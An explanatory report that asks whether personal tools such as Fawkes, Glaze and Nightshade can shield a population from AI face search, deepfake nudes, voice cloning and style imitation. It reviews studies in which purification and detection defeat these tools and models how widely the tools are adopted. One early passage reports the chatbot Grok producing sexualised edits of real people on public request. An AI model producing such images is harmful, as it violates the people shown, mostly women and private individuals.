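# Can individual self-protection tools defend a population against AI identity abuse and scraping?

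## What would it take for self-protection to protect a population?

Self-protection tools are technical measures that people choose and apply themselves to guard their images, voice, work, websites or accounts against misuse by AI. The best-known kind is the protective perturbation, or cloak, a small and barely noticeable change to a photo or recording that causes an AI model to process it incorrectly. Artists can also poison their work, altering it before anyone collects it so that a model trained on it learns something false. Website owners can publish a robots.txt file listing the pages that crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) should not visit, though the people who run crawlers can ignore it. People can also lock their social media accounts or send opt-out requests to companies that hold their pictures.

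Researchers began releasing many self-protection tools around 2020, after journalists reported that companies had copied billions of photos from social media to build face search engines. A tool that people adopt individually can protect its users well but do little to protect the population as a whole.

### What one person has to protect

Suppose an ordinary illustrator has a couple of hundred photos on social media, some of them posted by friends. Her voice is in a podcast interview, and her drawings are on a portfolio site.

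A stranger who photographs someone on a train can run the picture through a face search engine, find pages where that person's face appears, and probably learn their name and employer from those pages. According to its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, PimEyes offers this kind of search to anyone who uploads a photo and returns results in under five seconds. Such searches may soon go further. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* that Clearview AI, a company whose face search police forces use, has a prototype that could extend a match into automated research on a person's background and associates.

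The same photos can be used to make AI nudes, one form of non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images, real or AI-made, that someone creates or shares without the consent of the person shown). An abuser used to have to find a tool, obtain a photo of the target, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. On X, users can ask the chatbot Grok to edit pictures in a public reply, so one message is enough, and the source photo is often already on the platform. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public Grok conversations from February and March 2026 and examined the roughly 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. About 3% of these contained a sexualised image of a real person, and in nearly all of those cases the requester presented the target as someone other than themselves. Of the targets, about 81% were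 feminine-presenting and about 23% were private individuals. The 23% figure is rough because the model used to label the targets identified their public role correctly only 52% of the time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 2.2% of more than 16,000 respondents in 10 countries said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. According to UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse*, at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported such abuse in a single year. In some of those countries, the figure was one child in 25.

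A fraudster can clone her voice from the podcast, ring her mother and ask for money. People in the United States reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). That total includes scams that don't use AI. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, according to Huffman's *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (2026). Older Americans are one group whose losses are growing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Scams Drain Household Finances as Fraudsters Target Victims* (2026).

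Someone who likes the style of her drawings can imitate it by fine-tuning an existing image generator, which means training it a little further on her portfolio. A common method trains only a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original model unchanged, so it needs little computing power, and people share the results freely online. Scraping for training doesn't single her out. A developer's crawler copies her site along with millions of others, and her work becomes a minute part of the data behind a general-purpose model. This difference matters for defence because a crawler that meets an obstacle on one site can skip it, whereas a person who wants an image of her in particular will try again.

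### One photo's path through a face recognition system

Researchers have mapped the points of intervention more carefully for face search than for any other harm. In *SoK*, a survey of tools against facial recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) divided a facial recognition system into five stages and asked what a person could do at each one.

An operator first collects face images, either by scraping websites or by pointing a camera at people. The illustrator can post less, lock her account or wear a mask in the street. She cannot stop a crawler from copying a public page, because only the platform hosting it can limit download rates or detect automated visitors. She also does not control the pictures her friends post, her employer may require a photo for the staff page, and the state has her passport photo. Nearly 200 million US residents were in the FBI's face recognition database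 by 2021, largely because the bureau had access to driver's licence photos.

The operator then finds each face in the images, crops it and adjusts it to a standard form. The woman pictured can act alone at this stage. A perturbation can stop the software from detecting her face. Other tools replace her face with a synthetic one, but then her holiday photo no longer looks like her.

The next stage is the feature extractor, a neural network that converts a face into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Its developers train it on millions of labelled faces until the vectors are close together for photos of the same person and far apart for photos of different people. People could in principle spoil this training by poisoning their images, but one person supplies far too few. Most of the proposals that Wenger and colleagues reviewed require control over much of the training data. Developers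 who notice the damage can also drop the bad data and use another source, and many operators never train an extractor because they license a finished one. Developers therefore control this stage unless a very large number of users work together.

With a working extractor, the operator builds a reference database that pairs each known person's name with a feature vector computed from labelled photos. The well-known cloaks target this database. Fawkes, a free tool released in 2020, alters a photo before its owner posts it, so that the vector stored under her name is wrong and a later, unaltered photo of her fails to match. But the operator may have had an unaltered photo of her for years, and a modern system needs only one. Clearview once identified someone from a single reference image in which the person's face showed faintly in a mirror. Faces also change slowly, so an operator who holds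 a cloaked photo can keep trying to undo the cloak for as long as the face stays recognisable.

A person cannot remove a stored entry herself. PimEyes has an opt-out page, but the company decides what an opt-out does, and only a state can forbid the database. Even a ban may not be enough. In *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), Koever (2026) reported in October that PimEyes was still operating, although the EU had banned certain kinds of biometric face database more than a year earlier.

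The last stage is matching. Someone submits a photo of an unknown face, and the software computes its vector, finds the nearest vector in the database and, if the two are close enough, returns the name attached to it. The illustrator can defend herself with special make-up or patterned glasses that distort the result, but she would have to wear them whenever a camera might be near. The photo being searched usually belongs to the searcher.

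So a person acting alone can intervene during processing, in the reference database and at matching. Preventing scraping requires a platform's help, and corrupting an extractor requires many people. Policy debates therefore consider three kinds of protection. Individual protection is whatever a person applies for herself. Platform protection is a measure that a service switches on for its users, such as a limit on bulk downloading or a cloak on every uploaded portrait. It is usually on by default, so it also covers users who do nothing. Legal protection consists of the duties and bans that a state imposes on developers, platforms or abusers, and the means to enforce them. These kinds overlap, since a law can require a platform to adopt a default.

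### Protecting a user and lowering total harm

Suppose the illustrator's cloak works half the time, and that 60% of the material an attacker could use against her is under her control, while friends, employers and public bodies hold the rest. Her risk then falls by 30% (0.5 × 0.6). That is worth having. For the population, the benefit also depends on how many people do as she does. The simplest model multiplies three fractions:

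share of harm averted = adoption × effectiveness × control

Adoption is the share of people who use the tool, effectiveness is the share of attacks on protected material that it defeats, and control is the share of exposed material that the user can protect. All the values in the table are illustrative rather than measured, and were chosen to show how the arithmetic behaves.

| Illustrative case | Share of risk covered | Effectiveness | Control | Harm averted |
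|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in tool, 10% adopt, all at average risk | 10% | 50% | 60% | 3% |
| Weaker protection as a default | 95% | 30% | 60% | 17% |
| Opt-in tool, 10% adopt and bear half of all risk | 50% | 50% | 60% | 15% |

In a city of a million where 2.2% of residents become targets of AI-made nudes, as in the ten-country survey, there are 22,000 victims. The opt-in tool spares 660 of them. The default spares about 3,760, even though it cuts each covered person's risk by only 18%, compared with 30% for the opt-in tool. A city official who could have only one of the two would therefore be right to prefer the default, although a resident choosing for herself would be right to prefer the opt-in tool. The opt-in tool would need 57% of residents to use it to match the default.

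The fractions multiply, so the share of harm averted can't exceed the smallest one. If 10% of residents used a perfect cloak, it would avert 6% of the harm. If every resident used it, 40% of the harm would remain, because that harm would come through photos that other people control.

Public health researchers reason in much the same way about vaccines and screening. *Multisectoral, Combination HIV Prevention for Adolescent Girls and Young Women*, a study of a programme in Zambia, describes one of their frameworks, RE-AIM, which treats a programme's impact as the product of its reach, its effectiveness and three other factors that concern delivery and upkeep. *Test@work*, an evaluation of HIV testing for construction workers, explains that reach includes both the number of participants and whether they resemble the people the programme is for.

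The same point explains the last row of the table, where adoption is as low as in the first row but the tool averts five times as much harm. The formula should use the share of total risk that adopters bear, which equals their share of the population only if everyone is equally exposed. Adopters may also bear less than their share. If the 10% who install a cloak are careful people who post little and attract little attention, and they bear 2% of the risk, the tool averts 0.6% of the harm.

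Protecting only celebrities would probably leave much of the harm in place, because although an actress is far more likely to be targeted than the illustrator, there are very few actresses. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from a request board on the anonymous forum 4chan over six weeks in early 2026. They found that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, even though they counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities. Earlier studies had put the non-celebrity share at 4.7%, but some of the increase may come from where researchers looked, because a leading forum in the earlier work allowed only celebrity targets. The classifier that sorted the images was also right only 88% of the time on a test set of 100. If these proportions held generally, a perfect tool that every celebrity used on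 every picture of them would leave more than half of this harm in place.

The model's assumptions make it easy to work with but are sometimes wrong. It treats harms as independent, so that what happens to one person depends only on her own protection. Voice fraud violates this assumption, because a scammer can use a recording of the daughter to take money from the mother. The model also uses a single figure for effectiveness, although effectiveness depends on the attacker. Wenger and colleagues point out that the tools they surveyed were designed to resist systems that operate at scale and don't target individuals. Those tools will probably fail against someone determined to identify a particular person.

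The control term is also generous. It assumes that protecting 60% of the pictures removes 60% of the opportunities, which is roughly right for style imitation, where an imitator wants many examples. For face search and nudes, one unprotected photo can be enough, so leaving 40% unprotected can be nearly as bad as leaving them all unprotected. Wenger and colleagues see some hope that a steady supply of cloaked photos might gradually make false features outnumber a person's true ones in the reference database. Until that happens, the model's 3% overstates what the tool achieves against face search.

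Finally, the formula ignores how attackers respond to protection. It counts an attack that fails on a protected photo as harm averted, which is wrong if the attacker moves on to an unprotected person (displacement). How often that happens must depend on the motive. A man who wants a nude image of any woman can choose from many photos, while one who wants an image of his former girlfriend will look for another picture of her.

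## Do the tools work for the people who use them?

The calculations so far used an illustrative figure of 50% for a cloak's effectiveness. Researchers have been measuring the real figure since 2020, and it depends on who the cloak has to stop and how long its protection has to last.

### How Fawkes moves a face

Feature extractors respond to faint pixel patterns that people don't notice, so a tiny change to a photo can greatly change its feature vector. Fawkes exploits this weakness.

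Suppose the illustrator installs Fawkes on her laptop. The software comes with a feature extractor and looks through a public collection of faces for a person whose vectors lie far from hers. This person serves as a landmark. In the example that Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, use, the actress Gwyneth Paltrow is the user and the actor Patrick Dempsey is the landmark. The software pairs each of the user's photos with a photo of the landmark and searches for small pixel changes that bring the two vectors as close together as possible:

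minimise distance( Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ) ), while the visible size of δ stays below ρ

Here x is the user's photo, x_T is the landmark's photo, Φ is the feature extractor, δ is the cloak, and ρ limits how noticeable the cloak can be. The designers gave each photo its own cloak, hoping this would make cloaks hard to find and remove.

A company that scrapes the cloaked photo stores a vector close to Dempsey's under her name, so a search with her real face returns somebody else's name. Dempsey does not have to be in the database for this to happen.

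She does not know which extractor the company uses, so Fawkes computes the cloak against an extractor it has, called a surrogate, and relies on the cloak to fool others too. This often works because separately trained extractors tend to share weaknesses. In the original tests, Shan and colleagues reported more than 95% protection, and complete success against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When half of the company's photos of a person were uncloaked, protection stayed above 80% with a decoy identity.

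They designed their tool to protect against a company that wants to track many people, since someone who is after one person can hire a private investigator. They acknowledged that a company with many uncloaked photos could undo the protection. LowKey, which a different group released as a web application in January 2021, works on the same principle.

### How Glaze moves a style

Glaze comes from the same University of Chicago laboratory and protects artists against imitation by fine-tuning. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) describe how it works in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. The software locates the artist's style in a feature space and compares it with the styles of artists whose work is in the public domain. It picks a moderately different style as the target, because a very similar one would offer little protection and a very different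 one would require visible noise. Another model then repaints the picture in the target style, keeping most of its colours and composition.

Finally, Glaze alters the original picture so that its features move towards those of the repainted version, while keeping the picture visually similar (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *StyleGuard*). This applies the Fawkes method to style instead of faces. A visitor to the illustrator's site still sees her ink drawings, but a model fine-tuned on them might learn to associate her name with something closer to oil painting.

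Two other tools target the same kind of image generator, a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. Mist pushes the features of a picture towards a repeating black-and-white pattern. Anti-DreamBooth, designed to stop people from generating fake pictures of a particular person, disrupts the noise removal instead.

### The user moves once and the trainer moves later

The early tests of Fawkes and LowKey covered a single round. The user cloaks her photos, a company trains a model on them, and the researchers check whether the model recognises an unaltered photo of her. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argued that in practice there are many rounds. In each one the user posts new photos, and the model trainer, who has kept all the old ones, may change the training method. The user can also improve her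 cloak between rounds, but she can't change the cloak on a photo the trainer already holds.

Suppose in the third year the trainer finds a method that defeats the cloaks from the first two years. The trainer can train on those early photos, ignore everything the user has posted since, and recognise her. A better cloak in the third year doesn't help, because a model trained on photos of someone aged 20 can still recognise that person at 30. The trainer needs only one method that defeats the cloak she first used, so that cloak has to withstand every method anyone devises for as long as her face stays recognisable.

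If there were a one-in-five chance each year that somebody would publish a way to defeat a given cloak, the cloak would have a 33% chance of lasting five years and an 11% chance of lasting ten. The one-in-five figure is illustrative, but it does not seem too pessimistic given the record so far.

A trainer can defeat cloaks by waiting for better face recognition, even without knowing that anyone uses them. A trainer who doesn't want to wait can use the cloaking tool, which has to be public for ordinary people to use it, to cloak any photos and teach a feature extractor to place cloaked and uncloaked photos of the same person together. Users can't test their cloaks against the trainer's model because it is private, so they never learn whether the cloaks worked. Adding a secret random element to each user's cloak might prevent the trainer from learning this way, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues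 call designing such a cloak an open problem and point out that it would still fail against a trainer who waits.

### What the 2021 experiment found

The team tested the argument on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They treated 70% of each person's photos as posted online and the rest as test photos that someone might later want to identify. In each run, they chose one celebrity as the protected user and cloaked all of that person's online photos at the strongest setting. The system then matched each test photo to the nearest vector in its database. The team did this for 20 different users and averaged the results.

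The tools worked against an extractor that had not been trained on cloaked photos. It misidentified protected users 55 to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. After training on photos of half the celebrities and cloaked versions of the same photos, the extractor made no more errors on protected users than on unprotected ones.

They also trained a detector on photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. It caught 99.8% of the cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. An operator with such a detector can discard the cloaked photos and keep any unaltered ones. Detection might also harm users by drawing police attention to them for trying to hide.

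Waiting for newer extractors also defeated the tools. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one extractor, the surrogate it used to compute its cloaks. An April 2021 update fooled its newer surrogate every time and also fooled several older extractors, but it failed against MagFace, which other researchers had published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against an extractor that the team built from CLIP, a general-purpose image model that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey. Neither MagFace nor the CLIP extractor had been trained on cloaked photos.

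Switching to the updated Fawkes did not restore users' protection. The new version on its own fooled one extractor every time, but when a user had cloaked half her photos with the old version and half with the new one, that extractor made errors on only 6% of her test photos.

A single unaltered photo among a user's cloaked ones was also enough to break the protection. Shan and colleagues reported 80% protection with half the photos uncloaked, but their result relied on the decoy identity and came from a system that learned a general picture of each person from all the photos instead of looking for the single nearest vector. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues added that an operator could use photos from before 2020, before cloaking tools were available, so even a perfect cloak would have come too late for most people.

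The experiment was somewhat artificial in that only one person at a time used protection and the photos came from a curated collection. The scoring favoured the user, because the team counted a match only when the right name came first, whereas a police officer might look through 50 candidates.

The experiment is five years old, and designers have since tried other approaches. Some hide the cloak in coarser patterns that survive compression, while others disguise it as make-up. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (August 2026), found a weakness in each approach. Software that restores damaged photos can weaken hidden patterns, and make-up cloaks may fail when the operator changes to a different recognition model.

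### The record on artistic style

Artists might seem better placed than people hiding from face search, because an imitator needs many pictures and judges the result by eye. The Glaze team had also answered one early challenge, IMPRESS, a method other researchers published for removing Glaze's protection. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported several limitations in their own tests with its code, including that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who were not already famous enough to be in the original model's training data.

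Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, then ran a larger test of Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They protected 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available image generator, on the protected pictures. Crowd workers compared each resulting imitation with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. If the protection did nothing, workers would prefer the imitation trained on protected pictures half the time, so a score of 50% means no protection and one near zero means very strong protection.

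The score was 30% when imitators made no attempt to get around Glaze. The tool made imitations worse, but its original evaluation had implied a score of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned with a standard public package. They traced the gap to small differences between that package and the Glaze team's software, and artists cannot control which software an imitator uses.

They then tried four ways of removing or bypassing the protections. Most of the techniques were older than the tools. The best single method reached a median above 40% against every tool. It scored 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones, so the protection that the Glaze team had found for lesser-known artists did not appear here. An imitator who tried all four methods and kept the best image each time did at least as well as the model trained on unprotected art, although that model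 had only one try.

The study covered only ten artists, and the judges were not artists. Most artists the team approached did not want to take part in research that would expose weaknesses in the tools, though a few looked at imitations of their own style and agreed that the methods worked. Hönig and colleagues defend their choice of judges by arguing that ordinary viewers are also potential customers, so an imitation that satisfies them can take work away from an artist.

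### Why purification succeeds

Purification is processing that removes a protective perturbation from a file. It works because artists and photo owners want a change that nobody notices, so the tool has to put it in detail that matters little to human viewers. Modern image generators compress a picture to its visually important content and then rebuild it. Because they were trained on enormous collections of clean images, the rebuilt picture tends to look like a clean image too. This process can remove the protection while preserving the picture.

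Imitators can now remove protections with ordinary image models and no longer need special software. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, tested general-purpose models against six protection schemes, including Mist, a cloak against face manipulation, and several watermarks. The models removed the protections without being adapted to each scheme. They also did better than purpose-built removal software in the four comparisons the team ran. Newer and larger models did better than older ones, so ordinary progress in image generation weakens the protection on pictures people have already posted.

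For each scheme, the team reported the result from the best of eight simple instructions, which somewhat overstates the attack's success. But they also built new protections for two schemes with full knowledge of the attack, and the same models removed both.

Public access to the tools creates another weakness. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) learned the typical form of the perturbation from examples made with publicly available tools. It identified 99.98% of images protected with Nightshade, a tool that poisons training data, without flagging any unprotected ones, and then removed the protection. It also worked on Glaze, and a single model could recognise several kinds of protection.

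*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a small number of unprotected pictures by the same person or of the same kind, such as drawings an artist made before she started using a tool, or photos somebody took at a party or gallery. Since the tool is public, an attacker can run it on those pictures, see what it changes, and learn to reverse the change in the rest. On a standard test set of small images, a model trained on clean data reached 94% accuracy. Three of the nine protections tested cut that to between 14 and 24%, and BridgePure brought it almost back to its original level. An artist with ten years of unprotected work online is exposed to this method even if she protects every new picture.

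Martin and colleagues investigated why detectors find these marks so easily. They took nine pictures, made a Glaze version, a Nightshade version and a version with both of each, and examined all 36 images, including the originals, with LightShed. The perturbations had a regular structure that followed the content of the picture, and applying both tools made that structure easier to detect. The sample is tiny and the study used only one detector, but the result suggests that combining tools can backfire.

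A more random perturbation would be harder to recognise, but according to Fast Company Middle East, enough randomness to stop a system like LightShed might make the picture unrecognisable to people. Foerster told the magazine that her team had thought about how to build a much stronger perturbation but couldn't guarantee that nobody would break it another way.

### Edited photos and cloned voices

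Tools against AI editing, such as PhotoGuard, try to make an image editor produce a broken or irrelevant result when given a protected photo. The abuser doesn't need to train a model, so the tool has to work against an already trained editor on every attempt.

Even ordinary handling of a photo can defeat these tools. Zeng, Cao and Lin (2025) report in *GuardDoor* that compression or a little added noise can neutralise the protection. Social platforms routinely compress uploaded photos, so the protection may fail before an abuser sees the picture.

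Zhang and colleagues list 34 protections against AI editing, animation and imitation of a person. By their classification, designers had tested 18 of these against deliberate attempts at removal, but the classification does not record whether the protections survived. The other 16 had faced ordinary handling at most. Very few designers had tested a protection against commercial services, and none had evidence of sustained use outside the laboratory. The illustrator therefore has little basis for judging whether a tool would stop a popular chatbot from undressing her in a holiday photo.

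Zeng and colleagues propose building part of the protection into the image editor. The company that runs the editor would train it to recognise a hidden mark and to return something meaningless, such as a black image, whenever it was given a marked photo. A person could ask the company to add the mark to her photos. The mark withstood ordinary processing better than earlier perturbations did. However, it works only in the editors of companies that take part, so an abuser can use another editor, and each person still has to ask for the mark.

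There is much less evidence about voices. Hönig and colleagues extend their conclusion to audio in one sentence, based on the defender having to move first rather than on an experiment. That reasoning does seem to carry over, because a podcast interview, like a posted photo, is released once and anyone can keep a copy. A protective perturbation in the recording would have to defeat every voice-cloning program that appears while the speaker's voice stays recognisable, and the podcast's producer would have to apply it before publication. How much an audio perturbation would hinder a fraudster using today's software remains an open question. Some of the protections that Zhang and colleagues list stop software from animating a portrait to match a voice track, but they don't protect the voice.

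### How the defenders of the tools reply

Zhang and colleagues argue that a protection doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful, because it can still make misuse harder. They want researchers to stop promising absolute prevention and to measure the extra data, computing power and effort an attacker needs to get past a protection.

The effort needed to remove protection from images depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who imitates one illustrator needs perhaps 20 pictures. If cleaning each one took a minute, the protection would delay the imitator by 20 minutes. For a developer who trains on a billion images, cleaning all of them at a tenth of a cent each would cost $1 million. But if only 1% of the images were protected, the developer could clean just those for $10,000, plus the cost of running a detector on everything. These prices are invented, but they show that the cost for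 large developers grows with the number of people who use the tools.

Countering cloaks may have almost no downside for a face search system. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a system that ran its most accurate model first and a cloak-resistant model only when the first match looked doubtful. Fewer than 2% of unaltered photos needed the second model, and overall accuracy did not fall.

Detection can also help the user. An artist who wants her work left out of training data gets what she wants if developers detect the protection and skip the picture. Removing the protection takes extra work, and a developer with plenty of other images may not bother. Even a weak perturbation might therefore still serve as an opt-out notice. For someone hiding from face search, however, a discarded photo helps only if the operator has no other photos of that person.

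Another reply is that the tools give partial protection, which varies. On their website, the makers of Glaze agreed that the attack tested by Hönig and colleagues produced better images than their own version of it had. They said that Glaze 2.1, released in response, was stronger than earlier versions. They also said that the attack works best on pictures with clear colours and smooth surfaces, and on styles that the base models can already reproduce well, such as anime and cartoons.

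The results partly support this reply. When the imitator took no countermeasures, judges preferred the imitation of unprotected work about 70% of the time, so Glaze did make imitations worse. When the imitator used the best single countermeasure, judges still preferred the imitation of unprotected work nearly 60% of the time, but the protection was much weaker. An artist can't tell which case applies to her, since the tools don't show how well they protect her own style. In the study by Hönig and colleagues, countermeasures worked worst on artists whose style the generator imitated badly even without protection, so some of the artists who seemed best protected may have needed the tool least.

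The makers can also point to updates. Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze 2.0 and an updated Mist still failed against their methods, but Glaze 2.1 then specifically addressed those methods. StyleGuard, which Li and colleagues presented in 2025, includes purification software in the process that computes the perturbation. In their tests on paintings and celebrity portraits, it withstood the main known purifiers and some that had not been included in that process. Pleimling and colleagues did not test StyleGuard, so their failure to build a resistant protection does not settle whether it would withstand general-purpose image models.

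An update helps with pictures that an artist hasn't posted yet, but it can't change copies that other people already hold. If she replaces a picture on her site, an internet archive may still have the old one. Zhang and colleagues are optimistic for a different reason. They argue that the gap between human vision and machine vision is a lasting feature of these models, so protectors will always be able to find a new perturbation that works. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accepted much of this in 2021, when they wrote that someone could design a cloak against their CLIP extractor, but the two teams disagree about what follows. Even if protectors can always find a new perturbation, every old one could still eventually fail, and old photos carry old perturbations.

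The last reply is that artists have no better option. In UChicago CS's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*, a member of the Glaze team said artists would accept large visible changes to their work because losing their style would be devastating. An illustrator has to show her drawings to find clients, and she can sue only after the damage is done. A free tool with a small benefit is still worth using on a picture she would post anyway, if she doesn't mind the lost quality and time.

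Critics of the current tools differ on what should replace them. The LightShed team told the University of Cambridge that they wanted to help build better perturbations, and co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi spoke of a chance to "co-evolve defenses". Hönig and colleagues urge researchers to look for protection that does not depend on perturbations.

### False security

The argument for using a weak tool assumes that the user does not change her behaviour. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worried about people who would otherwise have kept their photos offline to protect their privacy. If such a person posts cloaked photos because she trusts the cloak, and it later fails, she is worse off than if the tool had never existed. Hönig and colleagues make the same point about artists who might otherwise have kept work offline.

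Suppose a tool removes 30% of the risk attached to each picture, and total risk rises in proportion to the number of pictures. An artist who posts 43% more pictures because she feels safe loses the whole benefit, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. In face search, one readable photo may be enough to identify a person. Someone who already has many clear photos online therefore loses almost nothing by adding a cloaked one, but someone with none who posts a cloaked photo gives up nearly complete protection from scraping for a cloak that might fail within a year.

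Neither team measured how many people trust a tool enough to post photos they would otherwise have kept offline. Their evidence shows that the tools can fail, but failure leaves users worse off only if people behave this way. That is plausible, particularly when a tool is advertised as strong protection, though most users may cloak only photos they would have posted anyway. The danger is greatest for the most cautious people, and it would shrink if the makers described the tools as an extra precaution for pictures that will go online regardless.

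### Protection at the moment of use

The user is at a disadvantage because she moves first, but in some situations the order is reversed. A shop that runs a face recognition camera at its door has to choose a model before the customer arrives, and the customer can then choose make-up or patterned glasses that fool that model. If the shop changes the model, she can change the glasses. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this tactic, called evasion, favours the person who evades because she can adapt last.

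A website can have the same advantage when it asks visitors to prove they are human. If bots learn to solve one kind of puzzle, the site can switch to another the next day, but it can't take back pages the bots have already copied.

The customer can use her advantage only if she knows something about the model. Shan and colleagues criticised earlier evasion methods for needing full access to the recognition system, for failing when the operator updated it, and for relying on conspicuous glasses, hats and patterned clothes. If the customer can't test the shop's camera, she has to guess whether her method will work, and she may not discover that the shop has changed its model until the camera recognises her.

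If the shop keeps its recordings, it can also search last year's footage with a better model. She can't change the glasses she wore then, just as she can't change the cloak on an old photo. Evasion therefore protects her best where the operator checks each face once and deletes the image, but she can't make sure that it does.

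## How many people take up protective tools, and how fast?

A cloak that someone breaks after two years still protects its users until then. How much harm it prevents across a population depends on how many people adopt it while it still works.

### How a tool spreads

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, proposed a simple model of how households take up new durable goods. The Bass model assumes that people adopt a product for one of two reasons. Some decide independently, perhaps after reading about it in the news, and others copy people who already have it. The yearly rate at which non-users adopt is

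p + qF

where p measures independent uptake, q measures imitation and F is the share of people who already use the product. Only the remaining share, 1 − F, can still adopt, so use grows at

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

and, starting from zero, reaches after t years

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

Suppose two free privacy tools appear on the same day. For both, p is 0.005, so about one non-user in 200 takes up the tool independently each year. Nobody copies users of the first tool (q = 0), but people do copy users of the second (q = 0.4). Once a tenth of people have the second tool, non-users adopt it at a rate of 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.045 a year, nine times the initial rate.

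| Years after release | Share using the tool, q = 0 | Share using the tool, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 23% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 41% |

The values of p and q are illustrative. The two tools have almost the same number of users after one year, but after ten years the second has more than eight times as many.

Even the second tool spreads more slowly than cloaks fail. If cloaks have an illustrative one-in-five risk of failing each year, about two-thirds would have failed by year five, when only 7.5% of people have the tool. Almost nine-tenths would have failed by year ten, when 41% have it.

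A cloak probably has a low q because its users have little to show anyone. The illustrator's friends see an ordinary holiday photo, and she never learns whether the cloak worked, so she has no success to tell them about. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) suggests uploading a cloaked photo and the original to a chatbot and asking whether they show the same person. This test gives users a visible result, but it reveals little about how the cloak performs against a face search company's extractor.

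People also stop using tools, which the Bass model leaves out. If 30% of users stopped each year, use of the tool with no imitation would level off at about 1.6% of the population, because as many people would then quit as start. Use of the tool with q = 0.4 would level off at about 28%.

Artists may be an exception, because they form communities that talk about AI. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) describes how the painter Karla Ortiz, who had given the Glaze team her entire catalogue for testing, tweeted the first painting anyone had protected with the tool. Artists who see colleagues post about Glaze can start using it too, even though the protection is invisible.

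The makers of cloaks could help find out whether q really is low for these tools by counting first-time users each month and how many are still cloaking pictures a year later. The two illustrative tools gain nearly the same number of users in the first year, but in the third year the one that people copy gains almost three times as many as the other. Growing press coverage could also bring in more new users each year, so the cleanest test would be an experiment. The makers could give a random half of new users a visible label for their profile or an invitation to pass on, then compare how many of each group's friends install the tool.

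### What people said they used in 2020

*Usage Patterns of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Coopamootoo, 2020) gives the best broad picture of voluntary privacy tool use, though it is now six years old. Coopamootoo first asked 180 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany to name the tools they most often used for privacy online, and sorted the answers into 43 methods. A second survey measured whether 907 people in the same countries used each method "very often", or rarely or never.

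The most popular methods required no special software. About 84% said they were careful about which websites they visited, and 83% said they limited the personal information they shared. The same share adjusted privacy settings. Ad blockers were the most popular technical tool, at 77%. About 43% often used a password manager and 38% a VPN, which routes a person's traffic through another company's server. Only 13% often used Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a site by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers.

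Those percentages are almost certainly too high for the general public. According to the Tor Project's *Tor Metrics*, about 1.37 million people in the United States connect directly to Tor each day, or roughly 0.4% of the population. In the survey, 32 of 303 Americans, or 11%, said they used Tor very often. The German figures are about 0.8% and 22%.

Part of the gap comes from different ways of counting. Someone who opens Tor every Sunday might fairly answer "very often", but would appear in the daily count only one day in seven. That alone could reduce a 26-fold gap to about fourfold. The Tor Project also estimates the number of users from the requests that Tor software makes for an updated list of relays. It divides the daily total by ten, on the assumption that an average user's software makes ten requests a day. The table by country leaves out people who connect through bridges, which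 are unlisted entry points for places where governments block Tor.

The survey's sample probably explains much of the rest. Coopamootoo recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its users are likely to be more comfortable online than average. The American and British samples matched their countries on age and gender, but the German sample did not. Its average age was 29, compared with 44 in the other two. One of the study's main comparisons found Germans more inclined towards advanced tools. Coopamootoo suggests that Germans may care more about privacy, but the sample's younger age could explain some of the difference.

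The ranking of the tools is more trustworthy than the percentages. A third survey asked 183 people which of two lists of privacy technologies they mostly used. Seventeen chose the list of advanced tools, which included Tor, VPNs and encryption, and the other 166 chose the list with ad blockers, privacy settings and private browsing. Photo cloaking would belong with the advanced tools because it needs separate software and an extra step before each post.

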